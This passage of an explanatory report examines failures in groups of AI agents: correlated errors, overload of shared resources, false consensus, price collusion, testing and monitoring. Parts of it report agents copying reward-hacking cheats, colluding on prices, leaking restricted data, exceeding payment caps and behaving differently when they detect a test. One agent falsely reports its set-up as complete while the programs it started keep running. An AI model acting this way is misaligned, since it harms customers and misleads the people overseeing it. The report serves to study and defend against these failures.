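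Anthropic's test of divided information supports the same conclusion. Groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but other facts, each held by only one agent, should have changed the decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. But even for the best model, dividing the facts among four agents lowered accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points.

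Progress on one failure doesn't guarantee progress on another. Ma and colleagues found that no model was safest on all five risks they tested, and that the models' rankings agreed only weakly from one risk to the next. Grok 4.3 had the lowest error rate on the discount, with one wrong email in 15 runs, but it leaked restricted information in all nine of its runs on the other workflow. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that strong models ranged from almost never copying a teammate's cheat to copying it most of the time. Two of the Claude models in that study copied cheats, so Opus 5.5's perfect record may not hold in other settings.

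Researchers have long suspected that the problem is coordination more than ability. Cemri and colleagues argued that neither standard message formats nor better models may be enough, because agents fail to keep track of what others know and need. *ToMAS* (2026) makes a similar case, partly from evidence that simpler designs usually match or beat groups of agents at equal cost. That is a good reason to use a single agent for any task it can do alone, but it is weaker evidence about how future models will perform in groups. The results for Mythos 5 suggest that ability helps more than the coordination argument implies.

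Some faults would remain even with much better models, because the agent lacks something that skill can't supply. An assessment agent could reread the fraud mark just before paying, to shorten the gap between reading and acting. The mark could still change before the payment goes through, unless the database makes the check part of the payment. Three agents with incompatible orders can't work out from those orders which language the company wants, however well they negotiate.

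## What happens when many agents act alike

More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they tend to make the same ones as each other. A group of agents built on one model can therefore all fail together, even if each agent rarely fails. Their similarity also affects how much they demand at once, what they decide as a group and what prices they charge.

### Why agents choose alike

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, then picks one at random using those odds. Two agents with the same model and instructions start from the same probabilities, so they differ only by chance until their tasks or memories diverge. Chance may add little variety if the model strongly favours a few answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that a model's code varied less than the code it had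 learned from. Changing the prompt or the amount of randomness didn't fix this.

Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

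A strategy that works only when one agent uses it can also fail when agents act alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but both do badly if they betray each other. When Anthropic's agents played it repeatedly and could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

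Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models. That seems right, and the branch name is the only one of these examples reported with a rate. But agents in one organisation often share a model and have similar instructions, and the flooded job queue suggests what can happen when they also run into the same problem.

When agents act alike, a small failure can become a large one even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose ten agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the organisation can cope with two failures but not three. If the agents fail independently, three or more fail together about once in 24 years. If they always fail on the same days, all ten fail together about once every 100 days.

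### When demand rises together

Agents can overload a shared resource without acting in perfect unison. In the running example, ten agents share a database that can handle 600 calls a minute. Suppose each agent makes 50 calls a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so it usually makes between 30 and 70. Average total demand is then 500 calls a minute, which leaves 100 to spare.

How often the agents use up this margin depends on the correlation between them, written ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's demand gives no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If n agents each have a standard deviation of σ and every pair has the same correlation, the standard deviation of their total is

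σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

For ten independent agents, the standard deviation of total demand is 20 × √10, or about 63 calls. The capacity of 600 is 1.58 standard deviations above the average of 500, so if total demand follows a normal distribution, it exceeds capacity about 6% of the time. If the correlation between each pair of agents is 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 148. Capacity is then 0.67 standard deviations above the average, and demand exceeds it 25% of the time. Each agent still averages 50 calls with a standard deviation of 20, so nobody would notice the change by looking at one agent's log.

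The table adds a larger group with the same average demand per agent and the same capacity per agent.

| Correlation between any two agents | 10 agents, capacity 600: time overloaded | 100 agents, capacity 6,000: time overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 0.00003% |
| 0.1 | 12.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.25 | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 30.9% |

Operators often count on busy and quiet agents evening out in a large group, which works well only if the agents are independent. A group of 100 independent agents would overload the database for about one minute in six or seven years. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of this benefit, and at 0.5 the larger group is hardly safer than the smaller one. Bringing overload back down to 6% for ten agents at a correlation of 0.5 would require capacity for about 735 calls.

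The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. One possible cause of correlation is a shared model, because agents that use the same model may respond to an unclear request with the same long series of searches. Agents with different models can also act alike if they share a trigger, for example if claims from a storm reach all of them on the same morning.

### When a second opinion adds little

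Correlated mistakes also weaken checks. Suppose the claims office's fraud agent and assessment agent each miss 10% of forged invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of forgeries get past both. If they miss the same invoices, 10% get past both, as many as would get past one agent alone.

Kim and colleagues measured something close to this by counting how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Other sources, including the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, sometimes give the 60% figure for both sets together, but it comes from the smaller one.

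The 60% describes how alike the wrong answers are. It doesn't measure how often two models get the same question wrong, which an operator would also need to know. Some of the agreement may also come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong on a question, for instance, models that answer it correctly will seem to share an error.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models agreed more than weaker ones even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

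This matters when one model grades another's work. In the same study, models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Their ratings were especially inflated for models from their own company. An agent reviewing another agent that runs on the same model could therefore approve many of the errors it should catch.

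The researchers also simulated hiring. Twenty firms were filling the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't only reflect the models' errors. Peng and Garg, two of the researchers, had argued in earlier work that shared rankings can help applicants on average, since a similar number get jobs and those with several offers have more choice. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low has few other places to apply.

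### False consensus

A group of agents can also reach a wrong answer by discussion, which Reid and colleagues call false consensus. They write that the agents may make the same mistake from the start because they share a model or instructions, or may start with different views and drift towards what most of the others seem to think.

In Anthropic's groups with divided information, every agent can reason well from what it has and still be wrong. Suppose four agents choose between repair firms A and B. All four have the same three facts in favour of A, and each also has one fact in favour of B that the others lack. If the facts are equally important, the four facts for B outweigh the three for A. But each agent sees three facts for A and only one for B, so all four begin by preferring A.

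The agents have to share their private facts and take each other's seriously to find the right answer. Anthropic compares their failures to those of human groups, which tend to discuss facts everyone already knows. People either keep their own facts to themselves or stop pressing them once the group seems to agree. Of the models Anthropic tested, only Mythos 5 usually overcame this problem.

Discussion can also override a safeguard. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the majority view tended to win even when the moderator's instructions favoured the other side. Agents also dropped plans that met the required standards when an agent with apparent authority preferred something else.

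Reid and colleagues suggest blind voting, in which agents answer before they see the others' answers. This should reduce conformity, but it wouldn't help with the choice between the repair firms, where all four agents would still vote for the wrong one. Making each agent list its facts before anyone states a preference would help more there. Reid and colleagues also suggest appointing an agent to argue the opposite case, and shortening the record of earlier discussion so that agents don't keep rereading the majority's view.

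### Prices that stay high

Agents can respond to each other through a market even if they never exchange messages. Economists often study this with the Bertrand game, in which sellers offer identical goods and the one with the lowest price gets all the sales. Each seller has a reason to undercut the others, so competition should push the price down to about cost.

Sellers can have less reason to undercut each other when they compete repeatedly. Suppose three sellers have a cost of 10 and all charge 15 for ten rounds, with one sale per round among them. Each earns about 16.7 in total. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 in the first round earns 4.99 in that round, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Software that aims only at its own profit may therefore do best by keeping its price high.

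Anthropic put between three and eight agents with the same costs in such a game and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

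Anthropic counts both explicit agreement and matching prices as collusion, but the evidence is stronger for explicit agreement. Sellers of identical goods in a competitive market also end up with matching prices, so the important figure is how far the shared price is above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues falls between these two cases. Three sellers with a cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could send each other non-binding messages, although their instructions didn't mention coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions favoured long-term returns, and in three of five when they also gave the agents a patient personality. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance.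 The results also don't show what would happen if the agents couldn't send messages.

It is unclear how well an instruction not to collude works. Huang and colleagues conclude that warnings are often insufficient if agents still gain from colluding. But in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost, below the level expected from ordinary competition. An operator would have to test the instruction with its own agents, and might find that it also removes most of the operator's legitimate profit.

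The best evidence from a real market concerns older pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. There was no published list of users, so the study looked for sudden changes in stations' behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors. It counted a station as a user if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met this test.

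The software raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them used it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the average increase at roughly 15%, and at almost 40% in small markets where every station had adopted the software. These are increases in the margin, not the pump price, so in those small markets a margin of 10 cents a litre would become almost 14. An earlier draft of the study had figures of 9% and 28%.

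Where all stations used the software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that cuts its price gains few customers before the others match it, so it has little reason to cut. This fits tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software and couldn't see whether competitors had the same product. Clark and Ershov add that there was no direct evidence of wrongdoing and that independently adopting pricing software would not break competition law in most countries. Each seller could therefore be fully compliant while customers pay more.

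### The Flash Crash of 2010

Prices can also fall because programs react alike. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. No language-model agents were involved, but the programs' reactions to each other are well documented in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the staffs of two American financial regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

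At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous and buyers scarce, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows an index of large American companies. The group's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the group had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts on an earlier occasion, when it used a mixture of methods.

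Firms with very fast trading software bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. With few other buyers, they traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose. For example, if volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program with a 9% target goes from selling 900 a minute to 4,500, even if nobody new wants to buy.

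The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. An automatic five-second pause then gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover.

Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that people could check for faulty data and decide whether it was safe to continue. Some firms then returned with fewer offers, and others withdrew completely. For a time, some shares had almost no genuine buyers or sellers. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than shortly before, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

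Pausing is a sensible precaution for one firm, and the CFTC and SEC note that its withdrawal may not matter much to the market. The harm came from many firms withdrawing together. An operator could create the same problem by instructing every agent to stop when a shared service returns too many errors. If all the agents stop at the same threshold and restart after the same delay, the service alternates between having no work and having too much.

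People still disagree about how much each group contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that the fast traders did not cause it but made it worse by selling ahead of slower participants. In a case about spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, the trader Navinder Singh Sarao later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). Misconduct therefore played some part in the crash, although the feedback between volume and selling did not require it.

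### How far mixing models helps

Reid and colleagues recommend using different models, but this may not be enough to keep agents from acting alike. The programs in the Flash Crash belonged to many different firms and still reacted together, because they were tracking the same prices and had similar reasons to stop trading.

In the database example, suppose five of the ten agents move to a second model. If agents on the same model still have a correlation of 0.5 but agents on different models are independent, demand exceeds capacity 18% of the time instead of 25%. If the correlation across models is 0.3, the figure is 23%. Using two models therefore helps somewhat, but demand still exceeds capacity far more often than the 6% for independent agents.

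Different models may not give very different answers either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because an operator has to test the models to find the best one, but an operator who has done so would do better here with one good model than with a vote that includes weaker ones.

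Evidence is mixed on whether differences between agents reduce collusion in markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that such differences generally weakened tacit collusion. Differences in model size, however, could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing several models in a market did not in itself reduce collusion. Some models led and others followed without anyone assigning those roles. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices also depend on how sellers deploy their agents and which competitors they face, so knowing which models are in a market is not enough to predict prices.

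A mixed group can also share a false belief. The AI Village agents that spent four days looking for an invented contact list came from several companies. Once the empty file existed, every agent could find it, regardless of the agent's model. Reid and colleagues conclude from this case that diversity can slow the spread of an error without preventing it.

Mixing models also has drawbacks. Agents with different habits may coordinate worse, as when one simulated driver moved left for an ambulance and the other moved right. Each additional model needs its own tests, and a weaker model chosen for variety may make more mistakes than the variety prevents.

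A second model is probably most useful where one agent checks another, as in the claims office. The operator can test both models on the same set of known forgeries and count how many get past both. If each model misses 10% and 9% get past both, the second model adds almost nothing, even if it comes from another company. Giving the checking agent different information, such as the repair shop's own records, may then work better, because it no longer relies on the invoice alone. Staggering the agents' start times may reduce spikes in demand more than changing their models would, and it costs much less.

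## Testing the assembled system before deployment

An operator can't tell from a diagram whether a second model or staggered start times will be enough, so it has to run all the agents together before they do real work. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues point out that failures between agents often take several rounds to develop, so tests made of single questions and answers generally miss them.

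### Setting up the test

The operator first decides where the system under test begins and ends. In the claims office, the system includes the four agents, the database and the rules that block payments. The data service, the customers and the reviewers are outside it, but they react to what the agents do, so the test needs stand-ins for them. The stand-in for the data service could reject any calls after the first 2,000 each day, and the one for the reviewers could clear 80 cases a day. Without a stand-in for the reviewers, the test would not show the growing backlog.

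The agents need the same models, instructions and tools in testing as in deployment. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues warn that a new tool or a change in the wording of instructions can alter how the whole group behaves. They suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, to see whether the results stay the same.

Next, the operator writes down which outcomes count as failure, preferably before the first run, because people can easily explain away a bad result afterwards. The claims office might list a payment made before the fraud check, a call budget that runs out before 5 p.m., and a customer who waits more than ten working days. Ma and colleagues define each failure by naming an operation and a property that it must preserve. For example, when several agents pay compensation to one customer, the total must stay under a shared cap. They record separately whether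 the task succeeded, since the agents can satisfy the customer and still exceed the cap.

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report recommends four stages of testing, which the claims office could apply as follows:

1. In a simple simulation, the assessment and fraud agents handle invented claims and can only propose payments.
2. In a sandbox (a closed copy of the real environment), all four agents work through past claims at realistic volumes, without real money.
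3. In a pilot, the agents handle a small share of new claims, and a person approves every payment.
4. In full deployment, the operator continues to watch for known failures and for new ones.

Starting small makes it easier to see which agent or permission causes a problem, but some problems appear only with more agents or more time. If the reviewers' backlog grows by 40 cases a day, it looks manageable after a one-day test but reaches 400 cases after ten days. The energy reserve described earlier took 14 to 20 rounds to run almost dry, so a ten-round test would not have shown how low the reserve fell.

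The number of agents matters too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that when agents imitate the highest-scoring strategies, large groups tend towards poor results for everyone. It also cautions that strategies profiled in groups of four over seven rounds may behave differently in larger groups and longer games.

A pilot can also hide problems. If people check every payment, they may quietly correct the agents' poor coordination, which reappears when the checks stop.

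### Load tests and what to compare them with

In a load test, all the agents request the same resource at once. The claims office could start its four agents at 9 a.m. with more claims than they can finish, raise demand until it exceeds capacity, and then return it to normal to see whether the system recovers. In the earlier database example, repeated calls kept the service overloaded for 40 minutes after new demand had fallen, so the agents' usual retry software has to be running during the test. The operator should record the longest time any agent waited as well as total demand, because an average can hide an agent that never got the resource.

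Test results mean little without a baseline, and the right baseline depends on what the operator wants to know. Running a single agent on the same work shows whether using a group is worthwhile.

The operator can check whether the agents are acting alike by comparing them with independent agents. To simulate independent agents from its logs, the operator takes each agent's record from a different run, shifts it by a random number of minutes, and adds the records together. In the running example, ten independent agents overload the database in about 0.09% of minutes. If the agents overload it in 5% of minutes when they run together, something is making them busy at the same time, and staggering their work may help. If the two figures are similar, the agents' limits are probably too high. Mori and Johnson used coin tosses for the same purpose.

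A third option is to calculate the best possible use of the resource, as the energy reserve study did. This shows how much of the loss the agents could have avoided. If the database answers only 350 of its possible 600 calls a minute while work is waiting, the system is wasting 250. Reid and colleagues (2025) also suggest comparing the agents' results with those of a human team, or with the system's earlier results.

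### Breaking the joints on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and observing what happens. In a group of agents, it is most useful where one agent depends on another agent or on a tool. The claims office could delay a fraud mark by ten minutes, give the assessment agent two different prices for the same repair, or switch off the fraud agent. If the payment block works, claims will wait while the fraud agent is off, and none will be paid unchecked.

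The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), included more than 29,000 runs. Small teams of agents did 100 tasks, such as shopping online and repairing software, with and without a fault in one message. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, though this share varied greatly depending on the fault.

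| Fault in a message | Example in the claims office | Failures with no immediate sign |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the content is missing | A claim summary arrives without the customer's past claims | 76.2% |
| The content is wrong | The summary gives the wrong repair price | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | Yesterday's fraud mark replaces today's | 10.0% |
| A request never arrives | The fraud agent never receives the claim | 2.3% |
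| A result arrives too late or never | The assessment agent gets no fraud result in time | 0% |

An operator that tests only by switching agents off would therefore be testing the faults that are easiest to notice. However, the study defined failure strictly, counting some runs with the right answer as failures because required evidence was missing. That standard suits an insurer, which needs the fraud check as well as the correct payment, but it may overstate the harm in other work.

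The layout of the team greatly affected how often a fault made a task fail. Of the tasks that succeeded without a fault, about 97% failed with a fault, both when agents worked in a chain and when a supervisor directed a worker. In a third layout, where the worker also sent its evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision, 37% to 62% failed, depending on the model. Switching to this layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, whereas switching models rescued at most 4.5%. The advantage came almost entirely from faults in the last handoff, where the second path still carried the evidence. It would disappear if the same fault affected both paths.

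What an agent can find out after the fault also matters. In one set of 110 runs by Zhou and colleagues, a tool result went missing partway through a task. The agents received a later result in 82 runs and succeeded in 74 of those 82, but they failed in all 28 runs without one. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same fault and outcome but differ in what the agent could have known. The operator should therefore record whether correct information became available later. Otherwise it can't tell an agent that ignored a correction from one that never had the chance to see it.

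Delays can grow as they pass through a group of agents. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system in which agents design, write and test software together. The job took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was under 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Some of the increase may be ordinary variation, since running times also vary without any fault.

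After a test reveals a fault, the operator needs to repeat the test exactly to see whether a repair works. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, do this by recording every response from an agent's tools and then rerunning the agent with one response changed. On the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised success after some timeouts from 30% to 100%. Retries can't help when a tool returns the same out-of-date information each time, and success in such cases stayed at three or four in ten whatever Mazumder and Lia tried.

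### How many runs, and which ones

The same agents can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so one good run proves little. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers need 149 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, and 2,995 runs for one that occurs in one run in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by p, the probability of the failure in a single run.

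If each run represents one working day in the claims office, 149 runs without a failure are good evidence that the failure occurs on fewer than 2% of days. But 2% of 250 working days is still five days a year. The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested, and it assumes that agents carry no memories from one run to the next.

Comparing two designs takes many more runs. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 2% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,100 runs of each design. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, cite a review in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

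Nobody can test every combination of settings. If each of ten agents has five possible settings, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each one for one minute, one after another, would take more than 18 years.

One way to choose tests is to cover every combination of settings for every two agents at least once. Ten agents with five settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and 81 are enough. Running each of the 81 tests 149 times takes 12,069 runs, or a little over eight days at a minute per run.

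This works if most failures depend on only one or two settings. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed this for groups of agents, and there is good reason to doubt it for shared resources. Suppose one of the five settings is full load, and agents make few calls at the other four. If the database overloads only when seven or more agents are at full load, a typical test in such a set would have too few, about two. The operator should therefore add the dangerous combinations from its map by hand, beginning with all agents at their limits. Introducing faults deliberately also reveals rare failures much faster than thousands of ordinary runs.

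### Company rules that span several agents

Ma and colleagues' EAIR project, published in October 2026, tested whether groups of agents keep an organisation's rules when work passes between them. It tested ten models in each of five simulated workflows, with 1,158 runs in the main experiments. The researchers counted a failure only if they could identify the point where agents interacted, show how that interaction contributed to the failure, show that the agents had broken a rule that mattered, and cite the steps in the record that proved it.

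In one workflow, five service agents handled successive contacts with a customer and could each pay small amounts of compensation. The total for each customer was not supposed to exceed $40 a quarter, but it did in 47 of 60 runs. Even the two best models exceeded the cap in two of their six runs. Each agent could look up earlier payments, but agents under stronger pressure to perform checked less and paid more. The simulated customer was opportunistic, so the rate might be lower with ordinary customers.

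Another workflow tested whether a reviewer would give more weight to evidence than to rank. An employee wrongly blamed a supplier for an incident, and the reviewer had to establish the cause. The official report blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the employee was an intern, and in 20% when the employee was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The reviewer also opened fewer records when the claim came from the vice-president.

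Two of the workflows involved the unapproved discount and the restricted personal details described earlier. In the third, agents chose who should review a contract. In 149 of 240 runs, they did not choose the reviewer who had the necessary policy documents. The whole chain of errors continued through to approval in only six runs, so an error in the middle of a workflow doesn't always reach the end.

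The project also tested repairs. One AI agent located the failure in the records, a second changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. The original failure occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs, 20 for each repaired workflow, and all 3 involved the discount. But new audits of all 100 runs produced 30 further findings, mostly related risks or other faults in the workflow. Some of these findings came from 9 of the 20 runs where agents now kept to the compensation cap. A repair can therefore pass its own test and leave other problems in place, so the operator should rerun the whole set of tests after each change.

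Twenty runs are also too few to show that a failure has been fixed, because a workflow that still failed in 10% of runs would pass 20 in a row about 12% of the time. The researchers tested the repairs on only one model.

AI auditors also differ in how many failures they catch. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 44 failures researchers had planted in a set of 100 records, but Grok 4.20 found only 18 with the same instructions. An operator should test an AI auditor on records with known failures before relying on it.

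### How well simulations predict deployment

Little direct evidence shows how well tests of agent groups predict what happens in use. The best comparison comes from chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

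The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, including how tools behaved. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The behaviour of a group of agents is probably harder to predict than a single reply, because each agent's actions change what the others see.

Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less realistic simulations. If the tests found no failures, the operator should instead multiply the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the tests, because multiplying zero would still give zero. After 149 runs without a failure, that rate is 2%, and a safety factor of five raises it to 10%. The OpenAI results suggest that a factor of five is not especially cautious, even for a much simpler system.

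Simulations of agent groups differ from real use in several ways. Many experiments use identical copies of one model, whereas a real group may include other models or a customer's own assistant. Simulating people can also distort the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes tests by Seshadri and colleagues in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

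The incentives in tests are often artificial. An agent that behaves greedily in a game for points may not do so when it negotiates over real supplies, and the reverse is possible. Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that this happened much less with real conversations than with standard tests, which is a good reason to use past claims in the sandbox.

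Agents also store memories and adapt to each other as they work, so after a month the group may behave differently even though nobody has changed its software. A short test can't show these changes, but one that starts with several weeks of accumulated memories might show some of them. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a copy of the system as tested, giving it some of the live system's inputs, and comparing the two systems' results.

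A second simulator may not reveal what the first one missed. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, tested agents that controlled smart homes. All 240 trials with lights passed in an advanced simulator, but a camera in the real homes recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. Another simulator agreed with the first on every case they shared. A brief flicker is harmless in most homes, but an error that brief in a payment system could send money to the wrong account. Comparing a few simulated results with real measurements is therefore likely to be more useful than building a second simulator.

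### What a passed test allows an operator to claim

Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the weak point is usually the argument connecting the test results to the system in use. They found no support for broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave, but they think narrower claims are possible. Their paper concerns military command, but the reasoning applies equally well to an insurer. They relied on published documents and inferred the difficulties from how agents work, without testing any system themselves.

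After 149 clean runs, the claims office could report that the system probably pays claims before the fraud check on fewer than 2% of simulated days, with these four agents and up to a stated number of claims a day. This result would not show that the system is safe or that the same rate will hold with real customers. It also would not cover failures that nobody wrote down before the test, or the addition of a fifth agent, even one that has passed every test on its own.

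The claim should also state when it expires. New tests should follow a new model, a changed instruction, an extra tool, a rise in claims above the tested volume, or memories older than any in the test. The number of claims can rise without any decision by the operator, so someone has to keep measuring it after launch.

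## Monitoring the behaviour of the whole system

A rise in claims above the tested volume breaks no agent's rules, so alarms on individual agents may not go off. The operator therefore has to measure the whole group while it works, using aggregate measures, calculated across all the agents, and records that connect one agent's activity to another's.

### What to record

In the claims office, the assessment agent paid a claim at 10:10 because of a fraud mark it had read at 10:02, although the fraud agent had changed the mark at 10:05. A useful log entry for the payment would look like this:

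| What to record | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Assessment agent, second running copy, with its model and version of instructions |
| What it did, and when | Approved payment of claim 318 at 10:10 |
| What input it had received | Fraud mark "clear", version 1, read at 10:02 |
| What it drew from shared resources | Three calls to the data service |
| What shared state it changed | Claim 318, from "open" to "approved" |

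Together with the fraud agent's entry for 10:05, this shows that the mark changed after the assessment agent had read it. Without the time of reading, the assessment agent would seem to have ignored a warning. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models groups of agents in the same way, recording which parts of the shared memory each operation read, when it read them and when it wrote.

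Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for every running copy, since two copies of one design otherwise look the same in the log. They also suggest recording what an agent inferred from its input. For the trip to Sydney, the log would have included the booking agent's assumption that the contractor was leaving from head office. The log should also record changes to shared files. Such a record could have revealed the problem with the AI Village's contact list early, because it would have shown that an agent created the file without a source.

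Separate logs are hard to combine afterwards. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so an investigator has to join the logs before following a request from one agent to the next. The usual remedy is to label every message with an identifier for the job it belongs to. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues does this and records each message's sender, receiver, channel and hash, a short code calculated from the text. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a message arrived unchanged, even if the operator has not kept the text.

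OpenTelemetry, an open standard for records of this kind, has common names for an agent's identifier, version, model, token use and errors. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are still in development, and they make recording the messages an agent received optional. There are good privacy reasons not to record them, but an operator who doesn't may be able to see that an agent acted but not what it was reacting to.

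The software around the agents should write the log, because an agent's own account may be incomplete. In the file-monitoring test described earlier, Ash reported that its set-up was complete while two background programs it had started kept running.

### Building the interaction graph

An interaction graph is a record of which agents affected which others, drawn as points joined by lines. An operator can build one from the log:

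1. Draw a point for every running agent and for every shared file, record, queue and tool.
2. For each message, draw a line from the sender to the receiver.
3. When an agent changes a shared item, draw a line from the agent to the item. When an agent reads one, draw a line from the item to the agent.
4. Attach the time and the number of uses to each line, so that people can look at a single hour or a single claim.

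The live graph is most useful when compared with the map drawn before launch. *SentinelAgent* (2025) does this for security, comparing a graph of the paths the design allows with a graph of the paths agents actually use. A line that appears only in the live graph is an unplanned link. A planned line that disappears can matter as much, for example if the fraud agent stops writing marks because the call budget has run out.

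A more detailed graph helps with tracing errors. In *BRA-Audit* (2026), the points are individual messages, tool results and pieces of evidence, and a line between two points means that one depended on the other. In the claims office, a line would run from the outdated fraud mark to the payment, and another from the payment to the customer's letter. Staff could follow the lines forward from a wrong mark to find every payment and letter that relied on it.

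A graph built from reads and writes overstates influence, because an agent may open a file and not use it. It also misses any channel that the log doesn't cover, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up on a software service. And some failures have no decisive step. For the overloaded database, the graph would show ten agents with ordinary links to the database.

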